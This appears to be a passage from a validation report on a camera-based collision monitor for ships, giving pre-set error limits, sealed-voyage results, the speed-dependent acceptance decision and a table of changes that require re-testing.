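| Limits set beforehand | 1 false alarm per 24 monitored hours and 20% of encounters missed, with the upper end of each 95% interval below the limit |
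| Assumptions | 1 encounter per 1,000 hours; 90 seconds of warning; one operator for three ships |
| Sealed voyages | 480 monitored hours at 12 knots on 40 days; 6 further hours lost to salt on the lens |
| Conditions | 288 hours calm, 96 with low sun ahead, 96 rough, in the same proportions as the route; fog and darkness untested |
| False alarms | 8 confirmed and 2 unresolved; counting all 10, 0.5 per 24 hours (95% interval 0.24 to 0.92): **within the limit** |
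| Unresolved cases | 2 alarms on dark shapes too distant to identify; no unresolved passes |
| Objects tested | 60 passes, 6 for each of 10 kinds that the designers had not seen |
| Missed at 12 knots | 9 of 60, or 15% (7% to 27%); 7 late alarms and 2 passes with no alarm: **over the limit** |
| Missed at 6.5 knots, from the distances recorded on the same passes | 3 of 60, or 5% (1% to 14%): **within the limit** |
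| Intervals if whole kinds are resampled | 2% to 35% at 12 knots; 0% to 15% at 6.5 knots |
| Weakest kind | Low grey raft, missed on all 6 passes at 12 knots and on 3 at 6.5 knots |
| Decision | Rejected at 12 knots. Provisionally accepted at 6.5 knots in daylight without fog, until sealed voyages at that speed confirm the false alarm rate |

The test plan named both speeds in advance. Otherwise, the team could have kept lowering the speed until the monitor passed.

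The report should also list the changes that make its figures out of date.

| Change | What the team has to measure again |
|---|---|
| Retrained perception model or new label list | Which objects still count as novel; both error rates if the monitor uses the model's outputs |
| New monitor software, including an update to a model that a supplier runs in the cloud | Both error rates, first on stored recordings and then on new sealed objects |
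| New camera, lens or mounting height | Both error rates, on new recordings |
| New threshold or merging rule | Both error rates, on voyages and objects not used to choose it |
| New route or season | False alarms, encounter rate and misses in any conditions not yet tested |
| Different speed, or more ships per operator | Warning time, alarm budget and the share of alarms that come in time |
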